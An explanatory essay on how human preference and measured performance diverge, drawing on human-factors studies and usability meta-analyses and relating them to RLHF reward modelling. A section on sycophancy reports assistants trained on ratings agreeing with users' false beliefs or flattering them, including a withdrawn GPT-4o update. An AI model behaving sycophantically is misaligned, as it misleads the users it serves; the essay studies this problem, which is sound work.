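# When human preference and human performance diverge: which should AI training target?

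## Preference, performance and training on human ratings

People often prefer a design, lesson or piece of advice that serves them worse than the alternative. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with tools and machines, treat this as a gap between preference and performance and measure the two separately. Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT partly on what people say they prefer, so the training can produce answers that people like more but that help them less.

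In one example from *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) showed people two AI-written plans for solving a word problem and asked which would help them solve it faster and more accurately. The problem was to find how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games and makes 4 free throws (one point each) and 5 two-point shots in every game. One plan subtracts the points from free throws and two-pointers from the season total, then divides by the number of games. The other divides first to get 23 points a game, then subtracts 4 and 10 to leave 9 points, or three three-pointers. Most people picked the first plan, perhaps because it follows the familiar advice to add up before dividing. People got the right answer at the first attempt 30% of the time with that plan and every time with the other.

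Both plans are correct and lead to the answer 3. The researchers assigned them at random, so the people who struggled with the popular plan were not necessarily the ones who had picked it. On average, only about seven people worked through each plan, too few for one problem to prove much. But the example shows that a choice between two texts can reveal little about how well people do when they use them.

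### Preference, performance and usability

Preference here means what a person says they like better or chooses when shown alternatives. Performance means how well the person does the task with a given design or assistant, measured by accuracy, time, learning or later results. A preference can be a matter of taste or a forecast. The people who chose between the basketball plans were forecasting their own performance, and most of them were wrong.

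Designers have a standard vocabulary for this. It comes from ISO 9241-11, the part on usability in ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018). ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and ISO last confirmed the text as current in 2023. The standard defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context. The three parts have their own definitions:

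- Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals".
- Efficiency is the "resources used in relation to the results achieved", where the resources are typically time, effort, money and materials.
- Satisfaction is the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the thing meet the user's needs and expectations.

Performance, then, roughly covers effectiveness and efficiency. Preference belongs with satisfaction, and usability researchers classify it that way. When Hornbæk and Law sorted the measures from 73 studies in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007), they put error counts under effectiveness, completion times under efficiency and rankings of preferred interfaces under satisfaction.

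Preferences between AI answers only loosely match ISO's concept of satisfaction. ISO treats usability as an outcome of use, so satisfaction comes from having used the product, although anticipated use can also influence it, according to a note in the standard. Someone comparing two answers on a screen has usually not used either yet.

### How RLHF works

A language model starts out as a system that continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large Meta model at this stage, prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the name George W. Bush, then continued with state governors, an internet gambling law and calendar facts. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of post-training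 that uses human preferences. Its classic form, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, has three steps.

1. Developers train the model on example questions with good answers, on the order of 10,000 of them, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts the choice by giving each answer a score. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts for this.
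3. The assistant writes answers to a large set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the third step, no person judges the answers, so the assistant learns only from what the reward model picked up from the comparisons, accurate or not.

The comparisons contain fairly little information. Some early projects let raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers then kept only which answer each rater preferred. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only the better of those shown, and all of them may be wrong.

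To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Suppose the reward model gives the first basketball plan a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 0.73, and the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 will choose the first plan. Only the difference counts, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, and equal scores would give 0.5.

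Training works in the opposite direction, inferring the scores from raters' choices. For each recorded choice, the developers compute a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the first plan and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. The training algorithm changes the reward model's parameters to make the total penalty small. This calculation uses the raters' choices but not the success rates of 30% and 100%, so if 73 in 100 raters choose the first plan, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 1 in its favour.

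The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score as a convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that the model does not imply that human values are a single number. The score reflects whatever features the raters were responding to in the kinds of answers they saw. The data do not fully determine the scores for other kinds of answers.

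This is one reason why developers usually restrain the third step. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write its objective as

maximise: average reward - (1/β) × KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model it started as. The number β expresses optimisation pressure, i.e. how strongly training pushes the assistant toward high-scoring answers. A large β makes the penalty for moving away weak and the pressure strong. (Readers of Lambert should note that he places β in front of the penalty, so that a large β there means weak pressure.) Developers can also apply pressure without any further training, by drawing many answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest score.

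### Verifiable rewards and mixed signals

For some tasks, a developer can check the result directly instead of predicting what people would think of it. A verifiable reward is a training score computed from such a check. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final answer, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is often a set of tests, such as a test that a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the tenth number. A request to explain opportunity cost has no comparable check, because clarity and completeness are matters of judgement.

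Reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. Rubrics fall between the two. A rubric breaks the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, a language model grades the answer on each, and the developers combine the grades into one score. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that this method depends heavily on the quality of the grader.

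But a verifiable reward usually checks the assistant's work, not the user's. Both basketball plans lead to 3, so a program that checked only the final answer would give them the same score and miss the difference between 30% and 100%, as the preference data did. The word "outcome" can mean either a correct answer or a helped user, which makes the two easy to confuse.

Current assistants learn from a mixture of these signals. Training on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage of post-training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), but it is used alongside RLHF, not in place of it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model of that name, describes training that combined checkers for logic and code with a preference-based reward model for tasks that no checker can settle.

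Training on human preferences can also interfere with training on verifiable rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes using RLHF after an earlier stage of verifiable rewards. When the developers applied RLHF to answers both with and without a written-out reasoning phase, the model became markedly worse at following instructions, and they could not fully recover the earlier stage's gains. They therefore limited RLHF to answers with a reasoning phase.

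So a developer has to decide how much weight to give each signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules of behaviour, and for whether users like them. The company writes that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour after training.

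### Sycophancy

The best-known fault that researchers trace to preference signals is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. A sycophantic assistant may accept a false claim, confirm a mistaken calculation or praise weak work. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it behaved this way.

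Shapira and colleagues use a narrower, measurable definition of sycophancy. They take prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief and score how strongly each answer endorses it, from 0 to 1. The model's sycophancy is the average score. A model that fully endorses the false belief in 30 of 100 such prompts and corrects it in the rest scores 0.3. Errors on questions where the user expressed or implied no belief do not count, because there was no belief to agree with. The measure also excludes flattery and excessive praise that involve no factual error, though other researchers count these as sycophancy.

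Who does the rating may matter here. The person who wrote a prompt has a stake in the answer that a stranger lacks, and for this reason Lambert lists as an open question whether the prompt writer and the rater should be different people. Preference and performance can also diverge without sycophancy, as they did with the basketball plan, which was popular but flattered nobody.

### Four possible targets

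Developers who want an assistant to serve its users could train it toward several goals. For example, a student with an exam in two weeks might ask for help with a homework problem. The assistant can write out the full solution, or it can give a hint and let her try the next line.

Her *stated priorities* are what she says she wants from the assistant in general. If she has said that she wants to pass the exam unaided, that priority favours the hint. These priorities are often too general to settle which of two answers is better, and people revise them.

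An *immediate rating* is a judgement given before the consequences are known. With homework due, the student may well rate the full solution higher. Immediate ratings are cheap to collect and exist for every kind of question, and standard RLHF uses comparisons of this type. They can reflect only what the rater can see at the time.

She gives a *hindsight rating* after she has seen what followed. She failed to solve a similar problem in the exam, so she may now wish she had taken the hint. This rating is better informed, but it is still an opinion, it comes weeks later, and she has experienced only one of the two possibilities. OpenAI moved some way in this direction after the GPT-4o episode. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

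A *measured outcome* is a result recorded independently of her opinion, here the exam mark. Her liking the assistant cannot raise the mark, but a measured outcome covers only what somebody decided to measure, and a single mark depends on much besides one evening's homework. Someone also has to justify choosing the exam mark, most naturally by referring to her stated priorities. ISO likewise defines effectiveness relative to specified goals.

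The choice among these targets matters only where they rank answers differently. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and knows enough to recognise the right answer, she will prefer it both immediately and a week later, and a checker will agree. Training toward any of the targets then favours the same answer, though perhaps more or less strongly. The choice also doesn't matter when the only result is whether the user likes the answer. Lambert contrasts two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with a question about who is president. The question has a right answer, but for a reader who wants only to enjoy a poem, enjoyment is the outcome.

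The rankings are more likely to differ when the consequences come late, when the user cannot check the answer, or when the accurate answer is unwelcome. Even if such cases are rare, they can affect training. Suppose immediate ratings and measured outcomes agree on 95 of every 100 pairs of answers. If the other five disagreements have nothing in common, they act as noise that more data will largely average out. But if the raters in all five preferred the answer that agreed with them, the reward model can learn that pattern, and the third step of RLHF will push the assistant toward agreeing with people.

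## Experiments in which people preferred the design that served them worse

Human factors researchers were documenting cases in which people preferred one design but performed better with another decades before developers trained chatbots on ratings. The standard statements of the problem are two short articles, Robert Bailey's *Performance vs. Preference* (1993) and Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens's *When Users Want What's NOT Best for Them* (1995). According to Raghavan and Perlman's *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective Ratings* (2000), Bailey summarised several studies in which ratings and results differed and argued for treating the two separately. Later researchers cite Andre and Wickens as a warning against choosing a display because users like it.

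In a typical small experiment from the same period, *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures* (Kissel, 1995), 12 people looked up customers' account numbers with three interfaces: typing the customer's name as a command, using a two-step menu to click a range of the alphabet and then the name, and scrolling through a single list of all the names. Five of the 12 rated the scrolling list best, although the two-step menu was faster. Everyone rated the typed command lowest, and it was also the slowest. So these people could recognise a bad design and still misjudge which of the two better ones was faster.

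Professional designers also make such mistakes. Human Factors International, a consultancy, describes a 2001 survey in which Bailey asked 101 website designers and usability professionals to predict which of two ways of typing on a phone keypad was faster. Of these, 58% chose the ordinary method over T9, which guesses the intended word from a dictionary. Nokia researchers gave figures of 33 words a minute for T9 and 21 for the ordinary method. The professionals did better on another question, with 77% correctly expecting typing with two hands to be faster than typing with one thumb. Bailey asked for predictions, not preferences, but designers rely on such predictions when they choose for others.

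These cases show in some detail how preference and performance diverge. Researchers tend to publish such cases because they are surprising, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how often the divergence occurs.

### Realistic icons and military symbols

The fullest set of cases comes from research for the US Navy. Operators in naval air warfare watch a map crowded with ships and aircraft and have to know what each one is and where it is going. Conventional displays show the map from directly above and mark each craft with an abstract symbol, such as a frame around the letter F for a fighter. Newer prototypes showed an angled, three-dimensional view with a small realistic model of each craft. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, report that users praised the models, rated them as preferable and expected them to help, but identified the symbols better in tests of naming,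 memory and search.

In one of the original experiments, reported in *Symbicons* (2001), Smallman, Oonk and colleagues asked 36 students to name the type of craft in each picture as quickly as possible. The students did not know the military symbols beforehand and had five minutes to study a poster of the images they would see. Those who saw symbols answered about 0.4 seconds faster and about 12% more accurately than those who saw 3-D icons. Letters on some of the symbols may explain part of the advantage, since an F prompts the word "fighter", but students also named the symbols without letters faster than the corresponding icons.

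Searching a crowded map is closer to an operator's work. In *Searching for Tracks Imaged as Symbols or Realistic Icons* (Smallman, Oonk and colleagues, 2001), 32 students had to find six craft of a given description, such as six fighters, among 48. Each student used one of four displays, which combined symbols or icons with a flat or a 3-D view. With icons in the 3-D view, the error rate was over 20% in searches for a type of craft and over 36% in searches for a heading. With the other three displays, the error rate for heading searches averaged about 1.8%.

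The researchers give two main reasons. Accurate miniatures of aircraft look alike because real aircraft do, whereas a designer can make symbols as different as necessary. The shape of a realistic model also conveys several facts at once. For example, an aircraft flying level to the north-east, seen at an angle, looks much like one climbing to the east.

Icons did help students find craft of a given speed about five seconds faster and, in the flat view, find headings faster. Searches by type of craft were slow only when icons were combined with the 3-D view. Smallman, St. John and Cowen (2002), in *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control*, found a similar division for terrain. People understood the general shape of a landscape faster in 3-D, but they judged which of two points was higher more accurately from a flat map. A user who likes the 3-D view may therefore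 be choosing the better display for only part of the job.

There is less evidence on preference than on performance. Each student in the two experiments used only one display, so the students could not compare displays. Smallman and St. John describe the users' preference without giving figures. They also report a design that did well on both preference and performance. The "symbicon" puts the letter from a military symbol inside a simplified outline of a ship or aircraft, which turns to show the heading. In a later search experiment, people did at least as well with symbicons as with symbols or icons on all four attributes tested.

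### The change table and instant replay

Operators also have to notice changes, such as an aircraft turning towards their ship. People are poor at this, especially after looking away, a failure psychologists call change blindness. Smallman developed a tool called CHEX (Change History EXplicit) to help. It detects each important change and adds a row to a table beside the map. Clicking a row highlights the aircraft concerned.

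*Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) summarises the two experiments behind the often-quoted figures for CHEX. In the first, undergraduates monitored an airspace and sometimes had to leave it to do mental arithmetic for a minute. Those with only the map correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. With 40 aircraft on the screen, people identified changes 80% faster with CHEX than with the map alone.

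The second experiment, reported in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005), added instant replay, a tool that seems more natural. It let a user returning from an interruption watch the missed period at 20 times normal speed. The experiment divided 35 people among five conditions: the map alone, replay, replay with markers on changed aircraft, markers without replay, and CHEX. Everyone worked through three 15-minute scenarios with about 50 aircraft and an average of 36 significant changes. The screen went blank five times in each scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes.

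People using CHEX missed no changes and responded 57% faster than people with the map alone. People using plain replay found only about 60% of the changes, roughly the same share as those with no tool, and were slower than every other group once the researchers separated easy changes from hard ones. Replay did worse than no tool mainly because it took time without helping people find more changes. Replaying a two-minute interruption took at least six seconds, and Smallman and St. John add that people missed new changes because they used replay so often.

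People given the plain replay kept using it, starting it an average of 31 times in the first scenario, 34 in the second and 31 in the third, although each scenario had only five interruptions. This is better evidence of their faith in replay than the claim that people expected it to help, which St. John and colleagues call anecdotal. But nobody in the replay group had CHEX available, so their persistence does not show that they would have chosen replay over it. People's opinions of their workload did follow performance fairly well, with lower ratings for CHEX and the markers than for the other tools.

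The groups were small, with 35 people in five conditions, though the difference in misses was large. The task in both experiments consisted almost entirely of noticing changes, so an operator with other duties might gain less from a table of changes.

### Weather maps and metro maps

In *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012) asked people which display would work best and tested them on the same kind of task. Undergraduates answered questions from weather maps, some of which showed variables the question did not require. The extra variables slowed the students down and caused more errors. Yet about a third of the time, the students favoured complex maps that looked more realistic.

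That also means they did not favour those maps about two thirds of the time, so they had some ability to choose well despite regularly erring. More tellingly, experienced meteorologists favoured the realistic maps as often as the undergraduates did and were more likely to want extra weather variables. They too were slower and less accurate with the complex maps.

Experts may prefer extra information for reasons that a short test does not capture. Hegarty notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Map Users, Less May Be More* that it could be useful in some situations. For example, a forecaster who expects to need the temperature soon might sensibly leave it on the map. But people in the experiment were judging how well the displays would work for a particular task, and the extra variables hurt performance on that task.

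Metro maps offer a case where the designs differ in style. *Preference versus performance* (Roberts, Gray and Lesnik, 2017) compared two maps of the Paris Metro. One was octolinear, the familiar style in which every line runs horizontally, vertically or at 45 degrees, and the other used smooth curves. Each participant used both. People planned journeys faster with the curved map, but their preference between the two maps was unrelated to their planning times.

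In a second experiment, people rated nine matched versions of the London Underground map and clearly favoured the octolinear ones. The third experiment used three maps of the Berlin network, all drawn to keep the path of each line as simple as possible. Planning times did not differ, but after using the maps, people gave them significantly different usability ratings, in line with the London ratings. The preferred Berlin map therefore did not serve people worse, but a designer who relied on the ratings would have reported an improvement that the planning times did not show.

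### Lectures and active classes

The same thing happens with teaching. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues studied introductory physics students at Harvard in *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom* (2019). Some students attended a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor. Others covered the same material in an active class, working on the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. Both groups received the same handouts, and they swapped methods for a second topic.

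After each class, the students said how much they felt they had learned and took a test on the material. They scored higher after the active class but felt they had learned more from the lecture. Differences between the students are hard to use as an explanation because the students were randomly assigned and then swapped. The instructors did not try to persuade anyone that either method was better.

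In the map studies, a person planning a metro journey could in principle check a clock, but students leaving a lecture cannot directly measure what they have learned and must infer it from how the class felt.

### Why people misjudge

Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that students mistake ease for effectiveness. A good lecture is easy to follow, while working on an unfamiliar problem takes effort and shows students what they don't know. Students take that effort as a sign that they are learning badly. The explanation fits the results well, but the experiment varied the whole form of the class, not effort alone, so the role of effort is partly inferred.

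For displays, Smallman and St. John propose an explanation they call naive realism, a misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic pictures. The visual system samples little of a scene and relies on rules of thumb for the rest, but seeing feels easy, accurate and complete, so people assume that a realistic display will give them an equally easy, accurate and complete understanding.

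Judging distance in a perspective view is an example. Hegarty (2011) explains in *The Cognitive Science of Visual-Spatial Displays* that widths in such a view shrink in proportion to distance, but depths (lengths running away from the viewer) shrink with the square of distance. If something is twice as far away, its width takes up half as much of the picture and its depth only a quarter. People tend to correct both by the same factor, so they double the depth when they should quadruple it, and see half the true length. Smallman and St. John report this error in 71% of the line drawings made by a large sample of psychology students. People do not notice the error because it is negligible within arm's reach.

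The first CHEX experiment also gave direct evidence of overconfidence, since people who had only the map lowered their confidence in their own ability by 26% after trying the task. Hegarty cites research in which people had more confidence in geographical data when the display was realistic. But Smallman and St. John concede that users may want realism for the better reason that they fear a designer will leave out something they need.

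Familiarity is the natural explanation for the metro map ratings, since the octolinear style is conventional. Roberts and colleagues attribute the ratings to expectations and prejudices about what good design looks like. They also identified people who seemed to believe instead that simple line paths make a good map, so not everyone judged by convention. People may also have preferred instant replay partly because it resembles rewinding a video, although St. John and colleagues did not test familiarity separately from realism.

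Appearance can also raise usability ratings. McDougall recounts a study by Kurosu and Kashimura in which people judged more attractive cash machine layouts to be more usable, a finding that later researchers replicated. It doesn't show that the attractive layouts were worse to use.

People can also go wrong by judging a design piece by piece. Smallman and St. John cite a 1995 study by Stephen Payne in which people rated layouts of stove controls by their separate features, although other features determined performance. *Display-control compatibility* found that people usually picked the better arrangement of displays and controls when the right answer depended on a plain spatial match, but did less well when it depended on anything else. This suggests that preferences are most reliable when the feature that matters is easy to see.

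The cleanest of these experiments tested novelty. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour or font and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers varied which version got which label and which one people used first. After trying both, up to 77% of people preferred the version labelled "new".

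Ratings shifted less than choices did. People rated the "new" search engine up to 7.1% higher. For the chatbots, ratings tracked preference instead of the label, with people rating the version they preferred up to 11.6% higher. The label also had a modest effect on performance. People missed 9.7% fewer clicks with the "new" mouse and had error rates up to 7.2% lower with the "new" keyboard, so beliefs about a tool can affect measured outcomes too. People more comfortable with new technology were no less susceptible to the bias.

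Because the products were the same, Ma and colleagues' experiment isolates a cause, which most of the others do not. The icons and symbols, for example, differed in realism, familiarity and appearance all at once. Familiarity and novelty are also opposite explanations, so one or the other can account for almost any preference after the fact. These explanations are more useful when a researcher has varied the supposed cause by itself.

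### Whether experience corrects the preference

Some of the enthusiasm for 3-D icons may have been premature, because it came from potential users who had just seen a designer's prototype. That explanation is less convincing for the other studies. The students in the physics classes, the users of the Berlin maps and the people comparing "old" and "new" products all gave their opinions after the experience they were judging. The meteorologists had professional experience of weather maps, and the replay users kept returning to the tool through 45 minutes of scenarios.

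Raghavan and Perlman had people look up answers in four sources and collected their opinions during and after the task. The sources were web pages with links, web pages with keyword search, paper documents with cross-references, and paper documents with an index. Accuracy was nearly the same in all four, between 76% and 78%. Answers took an average of 107 seconds with keyword search and 105 seconds with the paper index. Yet when people rated the sources' speed afterwards, they gave keyword search 6.9 and the paper index 4.3.

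Participants judged the sources more accurately during the task than afterwards. The cross-referenced paper was the slowest source, at 121 seconds, and people were less confident in their answers while using it. By the end, that difference in confidence had disappeared, and they rated the cross-referenced paper slightly above the faster index for speed, accuracy and usability, although the differences were too small to mean much. These later ratings matched the designer's predictions more closely than they matched the measured times, so someone who had collected only the ratings could have concluded that the designer was right.

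Experience did change opinions in other cases. People who had struggled with the bare map lost confidence, while people who had used CHEX gained it. Kissel found that people's ratings matched their performance more closely if they had used computers regularly for longer or knew more types of software, though a study of 12 people is weak evidence for this. McDougall also describes Marc Hassenzahl's study of music-player designs, in which perceived usability counted for more in people's overall judgement after they had used the designs for some time.

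Practice can also shrink the performance gap. In the naming experiment, accuracy with the symbols was almost perfect from the start, and accuracy with the 3-D icons moved closer to it over the session, but the difference in speed did not shrink.

Most of these sessions lasted about an hour or less, so they provide little evidence about preferences after months of use. Deslauriers and colleagues think students can discover the value of active classes for themselves over a semester, but may learn less in the early weeks because they distrust the method. They recommend that instructors explain at the start of the course why the more effective class may feel worse.

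## How often preference and performance agree across studies

Several researchers have pooled ordinary usability studies to estimate how often people prefer the worse design. Their estimates range from preference and performance agreeing in about three quarters of comparisons to agreeing only slightly more often than chance, partly because the researchers measured different things.

### Counts of agreement

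In *Measuring Usability*, Nielsen and Levy (1994) gathered 113 comparisons between interfaces for the same task from 57 published studies. The original articles gave too little statistical detail for a standard meta-analysis, so Nielsen and Levy recorded whether users preferred the design they performed better with, which was true in about three quarters of cases.

In a passage that Pittas (2002) quoted in a mailing-list post, *"Usability Must Die"?*, Nielsen and Levy write that someone who chooses between interfaces solely on users' opinions has "a reasonably large chance of success". They add that in many cases users still prefer a measurably worse system.

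Nielsen later described the same 113 comparisons with a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. In a 2001 article reproduced on downes.ca, he reported a correlation of .44 between performance and preference, and an update to the article gives .53 for websites. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, here 19% and 28%. The blog post *performance vs preference*, from the consultancy Research Collective, describes a similar pattern in the Nielsen Norman Group's 2012 comparison of 298 designs. Users tended to like the designs they did well with, with exceptions in both directions.

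Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) disputed that one kind of measure can substitute for another. In their experiment, 87 people solved 20 information retrieval tasks about programming problems, and the time they took had almost no relation to the quality of their solutions. According to Hornbæk and Law, Frøkjær and colleagues found no correlation among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, either in this experiment or in a selection of conference papers, and recommended measuring all three. If speed and quality can favour different designs, whether a preference agrees with performance in Nielsen and Levy's count depends on which of the two the researcher recorded.

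### Raw data from 73 studies

To get beyond simple counts, Hornbæk and Law asked other researchers for their original data. They started with 2,090 full-length papers published from 2003 to 2005 in eight journals and conference series, and identified 386 that reported at least two quantitative measures of people using an interface. They left out interfaces for driving and flying. They requested data for all 386 papers. Of the 184 researchers who replied, 133 agreed to share their data and 92 sent it. Nineteen of these datasets were incomplete, in an unsuitable format or unclear in their methods, which left 73.

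The studies were small, averaging 32 participants. Hornbæk and Law calculated the correlations within each study at the most detailed level the data allowed. For time and errors, that was usually each person's attempt at each task. Satisfaction was often available only once per person per interface, so they compared it with that person's average performance on the interface. They averaged the correlations across studies, giving larger studies more weight.

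The correlation between satisfaction and efficiency averaged .196 across 45 studies (95% confidence interval ±.064), and the correlation between satisfaction and effectiveness averaged .164 across 39 studies (±.062). Squaring these averages gives the share of variation that satisfaction accounted for, which was about 4% for efficiency and 3% for effectiveness.

Satisfaction correlated only weakly with performance, but the correlation was positive in 81% of the studies for efficiency and in 86% for effectiveness. These percentages are closer to Nielsen and Levy's three quarters because they also count the direction of each correlation and ignore its strength. A study with a correlation of .05 counts as positive, even though satisfaction in that study barely predicts performance.

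Satisfaction covers much more than preference, including annoyance, fun and trust. When people said which interface they preferred, the correlations were somewhat higher, at .309 with completion time and .243 with errors. On average, preferred interfaces were about 20% faster than the others and had error rates of about 13%, against 18%.

People were less reliable when they judged their own performance. In six studies, the correlation between perceived and actual success averaged .22 and ranged from -.23 to .80. In five studies, the correlation between perceived speed and recorded times averaged .30. Neither average differed significantly from zero. Hornbæk and Law call the correlations negligible, but with so few studies, the data are also compatible with a moderate relationship.

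Hornbæk and Law also tested Frøkjær and colleagues' idea that the measures would diverge more on complex tasks. Task complexity made no significant difference, but the way researchers measured success did. Effectiveness was not significantly correlated with efficiency in any of the six studies that graded the quality of people's work or had an expert assess it. Efficiency had a correlation of .441 with mistakes made along the way, such as missed clicks, largely because correcting them takes time, but only .155 with errors in the finished result.

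### From a correlation to a rate of agreement

A correlation of .196 and an agreement rate of 75% are hard to compare until they are in the same units. Suppose a user compares designs A and B. Take the difference in satisfaction between them and the difference in performance, scored so that higher is better on both. The two measures agree when both differences favour the same design. If the differences follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero and have correlation r, then

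P(agreement) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians.

The formula comes from geometry. After suitable rescaling, the possible pairs of differences are spread evenly in every direction around a central point. One line through that point separates cases where A does better on satisfaction from cases where B does, and a second line does the same for performance. The lines cross at an angle of arccos(r), and the measures disagree in the two wedges with that angle, which take up arccos(r)/π of the full circle. The measures therefore agree in the remaining 1 − arccos(r)/π. When r is 0, the lines cross at right angles and the measures agree half the time.

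For r = .196, the arcsine is about .197. Dividing by π gives .063, and adding .5 gives an agreement rate of about 56%. For r = .164, the rate is about 55%. Agreement of 75% requires an arcsine of π/4, or a correlation of about .71, much higher than any of the averages Hornbæk and Law found between satisfaction and performance.

The formula assumes that neither design is better on average on either measure, that there are no ties and that the scores are roughly normal. It also uses the correlation between the differences, which equals the ordinary correlation if the two designs' scores are independent draws from the same distribution. That is unlikely to be exactly true when one person uses both designs. Five-point ratings and pass-or-fail results are also not normal, so the percentages are approximate.

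Nielsen and Levy's correlation of .44 would imply about 65% agreement if neither design were better on average, yet they counted about 75%. Both figures could be right if one design tended to be better on both measures. For example, if researchers always compared a new design with an old one, and the new one averaged 0.8 standard deviations higher in both preference and performance, a correlation of .44 would give 75% agreement. Whether anything like this happened in their sample is unknown.

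The same calculation gives agreement of only about 40% if the new design is 0.8 standard deviations better liked but 0.8 worse in performance, even though the correlation is still .44. People who do better with a design may like it more than other people do, even when most people prefer the design that gives worse performance. So a positive average correlation is compatible with cases like the realistic naval icons.

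### Ratings given after each task

Sauro and Lewis (2009) found much stronger relationships in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*. They collected 97 datasets from 90 usability tests, mostly from companies such as Oracle, IBM and Intuit. The tests dated from 1983 to 2008 and included 2,286 people and 1,034 tasks, typically office work such as filing an expense report. Half the tests had 10 participants or fewer.

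When people rated each task immediately after finishing it, their ratings had an average correlation of .51 with completing the task, .47 with speed and .44 with avoiding errors. When they rated the product once at the end of the test, the correlations were only .24, .25 and .16. Some tests collected both kinds of rating.

The table shows the agreement rates that the formula gives for the main results.

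| Source and measures | Correlation | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hornbæk and Law: effectiveness and satisfaction | .164 | 55% |
| Hornbæk and Law: efficiency and satisfaction | .196 | 56% |
| Hornbæk and Law: completion time and preferred interface | .309 | 60% |
| Nielsen and Levy: performance and preference | .44 | 65% (counted: about 75%) |
| Sauro and Lewis: task completion and rating at the end of the test | .24 | 58% |
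| Sauro and Lewis: task completion and rating after each task | .51 | 67% |

In all but four of Sauro and Lewis's studies, one group of people used one product, so the correlations do not directly measure how people choose between designs. They show that people who succeeded at a task tended to rate it higher than people who failed, or that people rated easy tasks higher than hard ones. Someone could rate tasks this way and still pick the slower of two products.

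In *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, Sauro later examined 19,576 task attempts from an enlarged version of the database. People failed 29% of the tasks and still gave the highest rating after 14% of those failures. Sauro suggests a major reason is that people do not always know they have failed.

In these tests, the lowest rating was a better indicator of performance than the top rating. People completed 71% of all tasks and about 83% of those they gave the top rating, so a top rating raised the estimated chance of success by only 12 percentage points. Only 22% of the people who gave the lowest rating had succeeded.

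Hornbæk and Law argue against combining usability measures into a single score, because the measures are only weakly related and important information would be lost. Sauro and Lewis reply that a company choosing one product needs some overall score, and calculate that a composite of five measures would keep about 54% of the variation in them. But their analysis also separated the measures into two groups, with time, errors and completion in one and the two kinds of rating in the other. This leaves open how much weight to give satisfaction when one product does better on the first group and another does better on the second.

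### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from averaging. Nielsen and Levy compared average opinion with average performance for each design, while Hornbæk and Law mostly used data on individual people. An individual's rating depends on their mood, how generously they score and their luck during the task. Averaging over many people removes much of this variation, which makes any underlying relationship easier to see.

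Sauro and Lewis measured this effect in their data. The correlation between task ratings and completion was .42 across individual attempts and .68 across task averages. For ratings and errors, the correlation rose from .34 to .61. *Predicting Post-Task User Satisfaction With Weibull Analysis of Task Completion Times* reports an even stronger relationship among 68 tasks in tests of business software, where features of each task's distribution of completion times explained 66.5% of the variation in satisfaction.

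Group averages are useful to a company that must pick one design for everybody, because they show whether the group's favourite serves the group. Adapting a design to each user requires individual data, which show how well a person's opinion predicts that person's own performance. Averaging across users doesn't remove a mistake that most of them share, such as misjudging realistic maps.

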